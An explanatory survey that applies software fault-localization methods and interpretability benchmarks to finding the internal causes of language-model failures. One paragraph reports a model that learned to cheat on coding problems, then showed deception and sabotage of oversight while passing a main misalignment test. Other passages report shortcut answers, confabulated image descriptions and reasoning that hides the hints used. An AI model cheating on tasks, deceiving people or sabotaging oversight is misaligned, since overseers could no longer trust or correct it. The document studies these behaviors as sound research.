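A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit favors the right answer as strongly as the full model does. Mueller and colleagues plot faithfulness against circuit size and calculate two scores from the curve. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, and higher is better. It can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out edges that make the right answer less likely. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. Mueller and colleagues recommend the distance when the goal is to explain everything a model does on a task, including unwanted behavior.

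Finding an excellent tiny circuit barely improves a method's result on these areas, because circuits with up to 1% of the edges account for only 1% of the horizontal axis. A useless ranking, whose circuits have a faithfulness of 0 until every edge is present, has a distance of about 0.75 because the last two sizes tested are 50% and 100%. The random rankings had distances between 0.68 and 0.75.

When the circuit is known, the score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average. AUROC has the same problem with scale as the EXAM score. With one responsible latent among two million, an AUROC of 0.999 would still put that latent at about rank 2,000.

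| Method | Distance, names, GPT-2 (lower is better) | Distance, names, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) | AUROC, known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Replacing each edge and measuring the effect | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution, one slope per edge | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Attribution, slopes averaged between two inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
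| Attribution, slopes averaged between two activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Averaging the slopes between two inputs gave the best results overall. Surprisingly, measuring the effect of each edge directly, which attribution only estimates, did worse than a random ranking on the known circuit. It had the lowest distance on GPT-2, so it would have looked like the best choice from that result alone. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, since it is slow, and that the effects of replacing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of replacing many together.

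The second track is closer to blaming a concept. Researchers propose a variable that the model might use and apply a method to locate it in the activations. For example, a model adding 17 and 25 might keep track of whether to carry a one. To test the method, researchers replace the part of the activations it identified as the carry with that part's value from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the method identified the right part, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of tests in which the model gives the predicted answer.

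The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the activations using the proposed variable as a guide. The other methods learned which existing units to select. Sparse-autoencoder latents were generally no better for this than plain neurons, meaning the individual numbers in the activations. These are average scores across layers for Gemma-2 2B:

| What the method replaced | Continent of a city | Position of the right answer |
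|---|---|---|
| Learned directions | 75% | 77% |
| Selected neurons | 66% | 63% |
| Selected latents | 64% | 51% |
| All the activations at that point | 48% | 44% |

The questions about cities come from an additional dataset that only this track uses.

This result is a reason to be cautious about using latents as suspects, though it covers only two public sets of autoencoders and variables that the researchers chose in advance. On the carry variable in Gemma-2 2B, every method scored about as well as chance, and Mueller and colleagues note that the model may have no such variable. A low score can therefore mean either that the method failed or that the model doesn't have the variable.

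### Later results

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports no clear winner in a competition that used the same benchmark. In the circuit track, one team averaged the scores of several methods. On the name task with GPT-2, this raised the circuit performance ratio to 2.43, from 1.85 for the best earlier attribution method. Another team resampled the training examples and removed edges whose scores kept changing sign. This gave very low distances in most tests, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1 the distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for simple attribution.

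In the other track, a team added nonlinear steps to distributed alignment search, and the method's average score for finding a city's country in Llama-3.1 rose from 58% to 70%. But Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't use. The method may have learned to compute the country on its own.

Arora and colleagues later tested RelP, an attribution method that treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers while it calculates the slopes. On Llama-3.1, its average distance was 0.08, the same as for simple attribution. They also found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behavior of Llama-3.1 8B almost perfectly on a subject-verb agreement task, so neurons gave circuits as small as latents did. They measured the neurons before each layer mixes their outputs. Measuring after the mixing required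 circuits about a hundred times larger.

Other work casts doubt on faithfulness as a measure. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of same-size circuits that four discovery methods had found in ordinary language models. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, then counted how often it gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts (or, for one task, the correct answer). In 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

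Some disagreement is expected, since a small change in probabilities can flip a close answer. But the errors were sometimes much larger. In one model with a known mechanism, Geng and colleagues replaced the signals outside each circuit with zeros. Ranking by faithfulness then put the worse circuit first in 72% of comparisons between the known mechanism and an altered version. On average, these wrongly preferred circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the circuits they were ranked above. When Geng and colleagues instead used signals from other prompts, as MIB does, the error rate for this model was about 1%.

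### Finding a mechanism or finding a fault

MIB tests whether a method can find the parts of a model that perform a task, not whether it can find the part that causes a failure. A method that returned all seven lines that mid() runs in its failing test would have found the complete mechanism, but a programmer would still need to know which line is faulty.

The benchmark also mostly uses models that do the task well. Arad and colleagues say that they, like Mueller and colleagues, focused on tasks that the model performed with at least 75% accuracy. In the second track, Mueller and colleagues removed every example that the model got wrong, though they suggest that a later version could try to explain failures. A method with a high score on MIB may therefore be good at tracing how a model gets the right name but poor at explaining why it sometimes gets the wrong one.

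Chang and colleagues' INJ benchmark, described in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), is closer to a test with planted faults. The researchers inject a piece of text into chosen weights of a model, then test whether a localization method can find those weights. The correct answer is known exactly, but it is a set of weights rather than concepts.

Neither benchmark scores a ranking of concepts against a known fault. That would require models like the chatbot in the example, with faults that work through known latents or directions. Even such a benchmark would not test whether a method can explain what those latents or directions do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that circuit benchmarks have largely neglected this skill too, and have instead tested whether a method can locate the components.

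### What to report

For each fault, researchers should publish the rank of every responsible latent, the total number of latents and the rule for ties. Readers can then calculate any other measure. If the autoencoder has no latent for the responsible concept, the fault should still count as a miss, because leaving it out would make the method look better than it is.

The values of k should match how many entries someone could realistically check. A person might read 10. Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered with 100 latents, and Wang and colleagues with 1,000, so top-100 and top-1,000 are also realistic for automated tests. Top-1 shows whether the method could work without any further search.

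A random ranking gives the result expected by chance, but with two million latents it is very easy to beat. A random list of 100 has a 1 in 20,000 chance of including a particular latent. If 20,000 latents are active on the failing prompts, a fairer comparison is a random list of 100 of those, which has a 1 in 200 chance of including a particular one.

A ranking by activation difference is harder to beat. It only requires subtracting each latent's average activity in passing runs from its average in failing runs and sorting the results. When the good and bad answers follow the same prompt, the investigator has to measure activity during the answers or compare with a well-behaved model. If attribution does no better than this ranking on known faults, the extra calculation adds little.

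Finally, researchers should report how much the results vary between faults. If a method puts the responsible latent in the top 10 for 8 of 20 faults, its success rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22 to 61%. More prompts for the same faults would not narrow that interval much. The 148 pairs of answers about undesirable validation all concern one failure in one model, so they count as a single fault. To compare two methods, researchers should run both on the same faults and look at the difference on each fault, because some faults are hard for every method.

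## Correct outputs from faulty mechanisms

Suspiciousness scores treat a passing run as evidence that the parts active in it are not faulty. This can mislead, because a run can use the faulty part and still produce the right output. Software engineers call this coincidental correctness. For example, the program mid() runs its faulty line 7 on the input 3, 3, 5 and still returns the right answer.

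### Three conditions for a failure

A fault causes a failure only if the run reaches the faulty code, the program's internal state becomes wrong there, and the error carries through to the output. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two forms of coincidental correctness. In the weak form, the run reaches the fault but the state stays right. In the strong form, the state becomes wrong, but the error disappears before it affects the output.

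*An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives a short function that can show both forms. It should add 2 to its input but multiplies it by 3 instead. For positive inputs, it then divides the result by 4 and returns the remainder.

| Input | Value after the faulty line | Correct value | Output | Correct output | Kind of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
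| 4 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 2 | Failure |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Weak coincidental correctness |
| 5 | 15 | 7 | 3 | 3 | Strong coincidental correctness |

With the input 5, the error disappears because 15 and 7 leave the same remainder. Any operation that turns many possible values into a few can hide an error in this way. Abou Assi and colleagues compared the steps between fault and output in six Java libraries. Runs of the strong form usually had more steps than failing runs, including more conditions, divisions and remainder operations, although the difference was weak in two libraries.

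Only the weak form can occur in mid(), because the program prints the value from line 7 unchanged. Without the test (3, 3, 5), no passing test runs line 7, and the line's Tarantula score rises from 0.833 to 1.0. Line 7 ranks first either way, because the next most suspicious line scores 0.71 with the test and 0.8 without it.

### How often it happens in real programs

Abou Assi and colleagues counted both forms for the 395 real bugs then in Defects4J. They inserted two checks into each faulty program. One printed a message when a test reached the fault, and the other when the program's state also became wrong. Students wrote the checks by comparing the faulty code with the developers' fix, and two of the researchers validated each one.

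The tests failed 930 times. Another 35,466 runs were coincidentally correct in the strong form and 56,274 in the weak form, or 38.1 and 60.5 per failure, respectively. About 1% of the runs that reached a fault failed.

Most of these runs come from one project, the Closure compiler. Without it, the ratios are 7.2 and 8.3, and about 6% of the runs that reached a fault failed. A typical Closure test runs 734 methods, compared with 9 in the library with the smallest tests, and coincidental correctness was generally more common in tests that ran more methods.

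Coincidentally correct runs made up only about 6% of all test runs, because most tests never entered the method that contained the fault. Of the runs that did enter it, 77% were coincidentally correct, so these runs are concentrated among the ones that most affect the fault's score.

Jahangirova and colleagues studied the same collection and found no strong coincidental correctness when they tested methods individually. They generated 258,372 runs that reached a fault and compared the variables in the faulty and fixed versions of each method. The error was visible outside the method in 54% of the runs, and the state never became wrong in the other 46%. When they ran the whole Closure compiler instead, the error disappeared before the output in 11.4% of 528 runs, all involving just four bugs.

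The two studies probably differ because errors tend to disappear after the faulty method has finished. Abou Assi and colleagues traced 464 strong cases in two other programs, and in every one the error was still there when the faulty function returned. Testing a method on its own would not show the error disappearing later.

Jahangirova and colleagues found that errors disappeared before leaving the method in 3.7% of runs with planted faults, but in none of the runs with real faults. An experiment that uses only planted faults may therefore misjudge how often runs pass despite an error.

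A language model is more like the whole compiler than a single method, since an error in a middle layer passes through many later layers before it affects a word. If a model is asked which country the Eiffel Tower is in and wrongly places the tower in Lyon, it will still answer "France", because Lyon is also in France. Multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions should hide even more errors, because they allow few answers.

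### When misleading passes change the ranking

In mid(), the misleading test lowered the fault's score but not its rank. More misleading passes can change the rank too. Suppose users often include a guess when they ask a chatbot factual questions. The fault is a concept that makes the chatbot copy the guess without checking it. This does no harm when the guess is right, just as line 7 does no harm when x equals y.

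An investigator collects 50 failures and 50 passes. The copying concept is active in all 50 failures and in the 40 passes where the user guessed correctly. In the other ten passes, the user offered no guess. A second concept represents far-fetched explanations, which the chatbot tends to invent to justify a wrong answer. It is active in 45 failures and in five of the ten passes without a guess.

| Concept | Failures with it active | Passes with it active | Ochiai score, all runs | Ochiai score without the 40 misleading passes |
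|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the guess (the fault) | 50 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 0.745 | 1.000 |
| Far-fetched explanations (a symptom) | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

The symptom ranks above the fault when all the runs are included. Dropping the 40 misleading passes puts the fault first. It would stay first if 11 of them were kept, but would fall behind the symptom with 12.

An investigator who trusted the first ranking might suppress the far-fetched explanations. The chatbot would then keep repeating wrong guesses, but with fewer signs of a problem.

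### Two answers to the same prompt

The problem is most extreme when a good and a bad answer follow the same prompt, as in Dupre la Tour and Mossing's experiments. The model computes its activations on the prompt before it writes anything, so they are the same in both runs.

Any score based on coverage of the prompt is then useless. Tarantula gives every active latent the same score. Ochiai ranks them, but only by how many prompts activate each one. With 148 pairs, a latent active on every prompt scores 0.71 and one active on 37 prompts scores 0.35, regardless of whether either is related to the failure. Latents for common things such as English text or questions would rank highest.

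These passes are a kind of coincidental correctness. Suppose a faulty concept gives a prompt a 30% chance of a bad answer. In the other 70% of runs, the concept is just as active, but the random choice of words leads to a good answer.

A score based on effects, such as attribution, can still tell the latents apart. A latent's activity is the same for both answers, but the slope of the loss can differ, so subtracting one attribution from the other gives

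difference = (slope for the good answer − slope for the bad answer) × (activity − average activity)

The result explains why the bad answer was likely compared with the good one, but it can't explain why the model gave the bad answer on one occasion and the good one on another, since that was partly chance.

Investigators could instead record activity while the model writes the answer, when the two runs do differ. But once a model has begun a bad answer, latents that respond to bad text will become active whether or not they caused it. Symptoms like the far-fetched explanations would then rank near the top. Investigators could also sample each prompt many times and compare prompts that often lead to failures with prompts that rarely do. This gives a failure rate for each prompt rather than a single result that may be due to luck, though the two groups of prompts may also differ in subject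 or wording.

### Shortcuts behind correct answers

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI models often reach correct answers in ways their testers did not intend. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images from six benchmarks, without providing the images or mentioning that they were missing. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images. They often described the missing images in detail, and these descriptions looked much like those of real images.

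Some of that accuracy comes from guessing, since a random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time. But the questions also contain clues. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed the leading models, and it outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average.

Accuracy fell when the researchers told a model that there was no image and asked it to guess. A control experiment in which the model is told the image is missing may therefore underestimate how accurately the model can answer without one.

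These results show that a shortcut exists, but a model might still use the image when given one. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for more direct evidence in medical multiple-choice questions. Thirteen configurations of open models averaged 62.6% with the image, question and options, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the options. The researchers then edited the options to remove possible clues while keeping the same correct answer, for example by evening out the lengths when the correct option was noticeably longer.

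| Clue removed | Questions | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The correct option is longer or more specific | 306 | −6.58 |
| Only the correct option specifies something like a location or direction | 101 | −4.77 |
| Wrong options use conspicuous words such as "always" or "never" | 101 | −3.50 |

After the edits to length, models chose the edited wrong options 9.47 points more often and the unedited wrong options 2.87 points less often. This would be expected if length had guided some of the earlier correct answers. The edits may also have made the edited options more medically plausible, which would have the same effect. In a sample of 150 edited questions of all three kinds, reviewers judged 142 medically valid.

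Flawed written reasoning can also lead to correct answers. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) covers 10,734 pieces of reasoning by three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 50 to 69% of correct answers came with reasoning that scored below the study's threshold for soundness. The model with the highest rate also tended to write more, which gave it more chances to make mistakes, and minor mistakes may not have affected the answer.

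*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar gap in olympiad mathematics. When automatic judges checked every step as well as the final answer, accuracy fell by up to 65.5%. OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, got less than 10% of the problems fully right.

Sometimes a model passes a test while an internal sign of trouble is already present. In a study of emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, yet the toxic persona latent was more active in it. On other tests, the model showed increased deception and sabotage of oversight. An investigator who used only the main test would have counted all the model's runs as passes, and each pass would have made the latent look less suspicious.

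### Finding the misleading passes

The checks that Abou Assi and colleagues wrote identify misleading passes directly, but they depend on knowing the fix. They are useful for testing a localization tool on solved bugs, but a programmer with a new bug can't write them. *FPA-Debug* (2016) acknowledges that coincidentally correct tests are hard to identify because nobody knows in advance where the fault is.

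Software researchers therefore look for passing tests that resemble failing ones. *FPA-Debug* groups tests with similar execution records and flags any passing test grouped with failing ones. In *Kernel-based Detection of Coincidentally Correct Test Cases to Improve Fault Localization Effectiveness*, Feyzi and Parsa (2018) trained a classifier that also uses the order in which the program evaluates its conditions. On six sets of C programs, it found 89% of the coincidentally correct tests, and 87% of the tests it flagged were coincidentally correct. A grouping method found 69%, and about 77% of its flags were right.

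In the chatbot example, that difference would determine whether the fault scores higher than the symptom. A method that found 69% of the 40 misleading passes would leave about 12 of them. Dropping the ones it found would raise the fault's score to 0.898, just below the symptom's 0.900. A method that found 89% would leave about four and raise the fault's score to 0.962.

The investigator can drop the flagged tests or relabel them as failures. Feyzi and Parsa relabeled them, because dropping tests reduces coverage. With Ochiai, relabeling reduced the number of statements programmers would have to read by 15 to 17% on average, depending on how tied statements were ordered. But the fault's rank got slightly worse in 23% of the faulty programs.

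More recent methods use deep learning. One, from *Towards more precise coincidental correctness detection with Deep Semantic Learning*, was right about 80% of the tests it flagged in Defects4J.

All these methods rely on similarity to failing runs, and a symptom can produce that similarity as easily as a fault. Suppose the chatbot's investigator notices that most failures contain far-fetched explanations and drops the five passing runs that also contain them. The symptom's score rises from 0.900 to 0.949 while the fault's stays at 0.745, so cleaning the data widens the symptom's lead over the fault.

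Taken to the extreme, this reasoning can make any concept that was active in every failure look like the fault. For example, a latent for English text that is active in all 100 runs has an Ochiai score of 0.707. If the investigator assumes that this latent is the fault, all 50 passes count as misleading, and dropping them raises its score to a perfect 1.0.

### Which remedies work for models

Grouping similar runs will probably work less well for models than for programs. Two prompts about medicine will activate many of the same latents even if the model answers one from knowledge and the other from a clue in the wording. The groups may then reflect the subject of the prompts and give little evidence of how the model arrived at its answers.

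Relabeling a correct answer as a failure is also harder to justify in interpretability research. Programmers often have a fixed set of tests and need all of them, but researchers can usually write or generate more prompts, so they can drop doubtful passes and replace them.

Internal checks carry over when an intermediate step has a known right answer. In the inequality proofs, a judge can mark a step as invalid without knowing which part of the model produced it. For most behavior, however, nobody knows what the activations should have been. The model's written reasoning is an imperfect substitute because it may leave out what influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) put hints in prompts and found that the open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged them in 93% of its reasoning but in none of its final answers. The faithfulness ratings also depended on the judge, with one automatic method rating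 69.7% of cases as faithful and another rating 82.6%.

Reasoning that looks sound may also have had no effect on the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes between reasoning the model uses to reach its answer and reasoning that accompanies an answer the model reached directly from the prompt. Both kinds can agree perfectly with the answer, so researchers can tell them apart only by testing whether the answer depended on the reasoning.

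The most promising remedy is to change the input so that the faulty mechanism and the correct one give different answers. If a programmer changes the input of mid() from 3, 3, 5 to 3, 2, 5, the program runs the same lines but prints 2 when the correct answer is 3, so the misleading pass becomes a failure. The programmer only needs to know the correct output, not where the fault is.

The investigator of the chatbot can do the same by repeating the 40 misleading passes with wrong guesses in place of the right ones. If the chatbot copies every wrong guess, there are now 90 real failures. The copying concept is active in all of them and in none of the remaining passes, so its Ochiai score is 1.0. The investigator doesn't have to decide which correct answers to distrust. The edited options in *MedQA-MM* work in a similar way.

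This still requires some idea of what to change in the prompt. An investigator who never thinks to change the guess will keep counting those 40 runs as passes. Changing several things one at a time, such as the guess, the order of the options and the length of the question, makes such an oversight less likely. If the answers stay correct after one of these changes, the model probably wasn't relying on that clue, but it may have relied on another that nobody tested.

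## Failures with several causes

Even without misleading passes, a ranking can go wrong when failures have different causes. Ochiai gives its highest scores to parts that were active in every failure and rarely otherwise. That works for a single fault, but when there are two, each may be active in only some of the failures.

Two parts of a model can share responsibility in three ways:

- They are separate faults that cause different failures. For example, a chatbot gives some users bad health advice because it trusts folk remedies, and others because it agrees with whatever they already believe.
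- They cause a failure only in combination. For example, a chatbot invents a reference only when the user asks for a source and the subject is unfamiliar.
- They are redundant, so either is enough to cause the failure.

Suppose there are 100 failures and an investigator ablates the parts separately, then together. The table gives the number of failures that disappear.

| Relation between the parts | Ablate one | Ablate the other | Ablate both |
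|---|---|---|---|
| Separate faults | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Both needed | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Either enough | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Testing one part at a time works when two parts cause separate failures. If a failure occurs only when both parts are faulty, this method counts it twice, once for each part. If either faulty part is enough to cause the failure, the method wrongly finds that neither part is responsible.

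It is unclear how often programs have several faults at once. De Souza and colleagues cite an analysis of 72 open-source projects in which 82.5% of bug fixes dealt with a single fault, though the code may have contained others that nobody had noticed. In two experiments with several faults per program, the faults interfered with each other in 67% and 80% of the programs. Some hid another fault's failures, and some made them easier to see. In one of these experiments, extra faults made the first fault only about 2% harder to find, but the remaining faults became harder to find as their number grew. Multiple faults are therefore a bigger problem for an investigator who wants to find them all than for one who will stop at the first.

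### Two faults and a bystander

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 bad answers about health. Concept A, trust in folk remedies, is active in 60 of them, and concept B, agreement with the user's own diagnosis, is active in the other 40. Neither is active in any good answer. Concept C, symptoms, is harmless, but because people with symptoms ask for advice, it is active in all 100 bad answers and in 20 good ones.

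| Concept | Failures | Passes | Ochiai, all failures | Ochiai, A's 60 failures | Ochiai, B's 40 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fault) | 60 | 0 | 0.775 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B (fault) | 40 | 0 | 0.632 | 0 | 1.0 |
| C (harmless) | 100 | 20 | 0.913 | 0.866 | 0.816 |

When all the failures are scored together, Ochiai ranks the harmless concept, C, first because it lowers A's score for the 40 failures that A had nothing to do with, and B's for the other 60. DStar lowers their scores more strongly, giving C 500, A 90 and B 27. Tarantula would rank A and B above C, since both score 1.0. But a great many of the two million latents might also score 1.0 just because they were active in a single failure and no passes.

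Splitting the failures by cause solves the problem. The investigator compares A's 60 failures with all the passes, then B's 40 failures with all the passes, and each fault ranks first in its own group. The split can contain some errors. In a group of 60 failures, A stays ahead of C as long as more than 45 are A's. In a group of 40, at least 27 must be B's.

Failures with several causes are hard to sort because nobody knows the causes at the start. Software researchers have tried grouping failing tests that ran similar code, but one study in de Souza and colleagues' survey concluded that pure groups are infeasible. If the groups share program parts, several programmers can end up looking for the same fault, and if they share tests, some groups may contain no fault.

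### Setting aside the explained failures

*Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative Test Suite Reduction* (2023) presents FLITSR, a method that needs no groups. It works with any suspiciousness formula:

1. Score every part of the program and note the one with the highest score.
2. Set aside all the failing tests that ran this part, but keep the passing tests.
3. Repeat with the remaining failing tests until there are none left.
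4. Go back through the noted parts, starting with the last. Keep a part only if it ran in a failing test that none of the parts kept so far ran in.
5. Move the parts that remain to the top of the ranking, in the order in which the method noted them.

FLITSR fails in the example. It notes C first, and since C was active in all 100 failures, it has no failures left to examine, so C stays at the top.

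A small change makes it work. Suppose C was active in only 95 of the failures, 57 of A's and 38 of B's.

| Round | Failures left | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Noted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.775 | 0.632 | 0.886 | C |
| 2 | 5 | 0.775 | 0.632 | 0 | A |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | B |

FLITSR then goes back through the list. It keeps B, which accounts for 40 of the original failures, and A, which accounts for the other 60. These include all 95 of C's failures, so FLITSR drops C, and the new ranking starts with A and B. FLITSR could detect that something other than C was responsible because five failures occurred without C.

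A variant called FLITSR* handles parts that are active in every failure. After one complete run, it removes the parts it has kept and runs again on the rest. In the original example, the second run finds A and B, so the final order is C, A, B. An investigator would inspect one non-faulty concept, C, before reaching both faults.

The study tested FLITSR on 75,000 versions of 15 Java programs with up to 32 injected faults. In the versions with 32 faults, a programmer following Ochiai's ranking would inspect 104 non-faulty methods on average before reaching the median fault, the one halfway down the list of faults. FLITSR reduced this to 65, and FLITSR* to 49. In versions with a single fault, FLITSR did not change Ochiai's results.

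The study also used 326 versions of programs from Defects4J with up to 14 real faults. Older versions often contain bugs that developers discovered only later, and tests written later expose these bugs. The study reports 30 to 90% less wasted effort overall, but the results for real faults varied a lot between projects. The table gives the average number of fault-free methods that a programmer would inspect before reaching a fault.

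| Project | First fault: Ochiai | First fault: FLITSR | First fault: FLITSR* | Median fault: Ochiai | Median fault: FLITSR | Median fault: FLITSR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | 5.4 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 37.5 | 22.7 | 7.1 |
| Closure | 108.1 | 97.2 | 48.4 | 922.6 | 924.9 | 643.3 |
| Lang | 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 30.5 | 30.5 | 24.5 |
| Math | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 19.8 | 13.2 | 12.5 |
| Time | 2.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 254.7 | 187.1 | 19.3 |

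In Time, FLITSR* moved the median fault much closer to the top of the ranking but made the first fault harder to find. In Closure, a programmer would still have to read hundreds of non-faulty methods to reach the median fault.

Chatterjee, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Automated Spectrum Based Fault Localization for Multiple Faults*, take a similar approach with their tool ARTEMIS. It simulates repairing one of the top-ranked parts by relabeling nearly all the failures that ran it as passes, then recalculates the scores. It does this for several parts and combinations of parts, and gives each part its highest score from any simulation. In the three-concept example, simulating the repair of either A or B raises the other's score to 1.0. C never scores above 0.913, so both faults rank above it.

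On 1,526 faults in six Java projects, ARTEMIS improved the EXAM score by about 17% on average compared with six ordinary formulas. It ranked 50% of the faults in the top ten, compared with 46% for Ochiai, and both ranked 8% first.

ARTEMIS simulates repairs because real ones take time. With a model, an investigator can ablate a concept as a stand-in for a repair and rerun the prompts. If all 100 failures remain after ablating C, C probably isn't a cause. If ablating A removes 60 of them, the investigator can rerank the concepts using the remaining 40. Ablation can still mislead, because a chatbot that no longer recognizes symptoms may stop giving bad advice about them, which would make C look like a cause.

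### Causes that must combine

Suppose the chatbot that invents references has one concept for requests for sources and another for unfamiliar subjects. Both are active in all 100 failures. Each is also active without the other in 60 passes, so each has an Ochiai score of 0.791. A concept for academic language, active in 95 failures and 10 passes, scores 0.927 and ranks first.

The investigator could treat the two concepts as a single suspect that counts as active only when both are. This pair scores 1.0. But if 20,000 latents are active on the failing prompts, there are about 200 million pairs. Considering only the 100 highest-ranked latents reduces this to 4,950 pairs, but would miss the right pair if either of its latents ranked below the top 100.

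Ablating either concept stops the failures, so the choice may not matter to someone who only wants to stop them. But it would be wrong to conclude that requests for sources generally lead to invented references, and ablating the concept of a request for sources might also stop the chatbot from giving real ones.

Adding a concept to a passing run provides the missing information. When the chatbot answers a question about a familiar subject, adding the concept for source requests alone doesn't make it invent a reference, but adding it together with the concept for unfamiliar subjects does.

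In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort the connections inside a model by how they combine to produce a behavior. Connections that are all needed together form an AND gate, redundant ones form an OR gate, and those that each contribute their own share form an ADDER gate. Removing connections from a run that shows the behavior reveals all of an AND gate but misses at least some of an OR gate. Restoring connections in a run that lacks the behavior does the reverse. Both tests reveal ADDER gates, so a connection found only by removal belongs to an AND gate, and one found only by restoration belongs to an OR gate.

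This avoids testing every combination of parts, which quickly becomes infeasible. However, the two tests must be equally strict. Otherwise, the stricter test will miss some parts of an ADDER gate that the other finds, and the method will misclassify them.

### Causes that cover for each other

Redundancy can cause ablation to miss the source of a failure. Suppose part P of a model raises the score of a bad answer by 2.0 while part Q does nothing, but Q raises the score by 1.8 if P is missing. Ablating P then lowers the score by only 0.2.

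| Ablated | Contribution of P | Contribution of Q | Drop in the bad answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 0 | |
| P | 0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Q | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| P and Q | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

An investigator who ignores effects smaller than 0.5 would rule out both parts, although together they cause the whole effect. Attribution doesn't help when it correctly estimates the effect of ablating each part alone. Checking which parts are active could identify P, but not Q, which becomes active only after P is removed.

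Researchers first documented such backups in GPT-2, when it was completing sentences with the right name. Three attention heads help write that name, and eight others compensate when researchers remove those three. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one contributed more. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have encouraged backups. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested individual heads on a million tokens of ordinary text. When they removed a head in a later layer, other parts of the model often compensated, but only partly.

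McGrath and colleagues also compared how much each layer directly contributed to the answer with how much ablating the layer reduced support for that answer. Ablation should have at least as large an effect, because it can also disrupt later layers, but for most prompts and layers its effect was smaller. In the example, P contributes 2.0 toward the bad answer, but ablating it reduces support for that answer by only 0.2. This gap is a warning sign because it suggests that something is compensating.

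Q is much easier to find once an investigator has found P. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablate each candidate in the intact model and again after removing the known parts, then rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. Removing P raises Q's effect from 0 to 1.8. Gong, Lu and colleagues also prove that a completely inactive backup can look identical to an irrelevant part on any score that uses only a part's activity, slope and ablation effect in the intact model.

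On the name task, GPT-2 normally scores the right name 2.57 points above the wrong one. Removing the three main heads lowered this lead only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads lowered the lead by 1.30 points, nearly twice the sum of their individual effects.

The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best attribution method applied to the intact model. It placed four of the eight backups in its top eight and six in its top twenty. When Gong and colleagues instead removed three other heads with a similar overall effect on the model, the figure fell to about 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are removed, not just on the damage. Ranking heads by how closely their activity in the intact model rose and fell with that of the three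 main heads did almost as well, at 93%, but removing the top eight heads in that ranking reproduced the effect of removing the real backups less well.

The results were weaker in twelve tests on four mechanisms in GPT-2. The scores agreed with a separate measure of compensation in eleven of the tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires someone to identify the main parts first.

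Without such a starting point, joint ablation takes many more runs. Ablating Dupre la Tour and Mossing's top 100 latents one at a time takes 29,600 runs, while ablating every pair would take about 1.5 million and every group of three about 48 million. If one latent is already suspected, ablating it together with each of the other 99 would take only about 29,300 runs.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups become active when the main part is removed. They propose that the compensating parts are counterweights, which respond to the main part all the time. Suppose the main part, P, raises the bad answer's score by 2.0 and a counterweight responds by lowering it by 1.0. Removing P also removes the counterweight's response, so the score falls by 1.0 instead of 2.0, although nothing has taken over P's function.

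They tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. They weakened the signal from these neurons in steps, eventually reversing it, and measured how other parts responded. The contributions of 68 of 81 later parts changed roughly linearly, whereas a backup that switches on when needed would do nothing at first and then become active. Of those 68 parts, 52 changed in the opposite direction to the main signal, as counterweights do.

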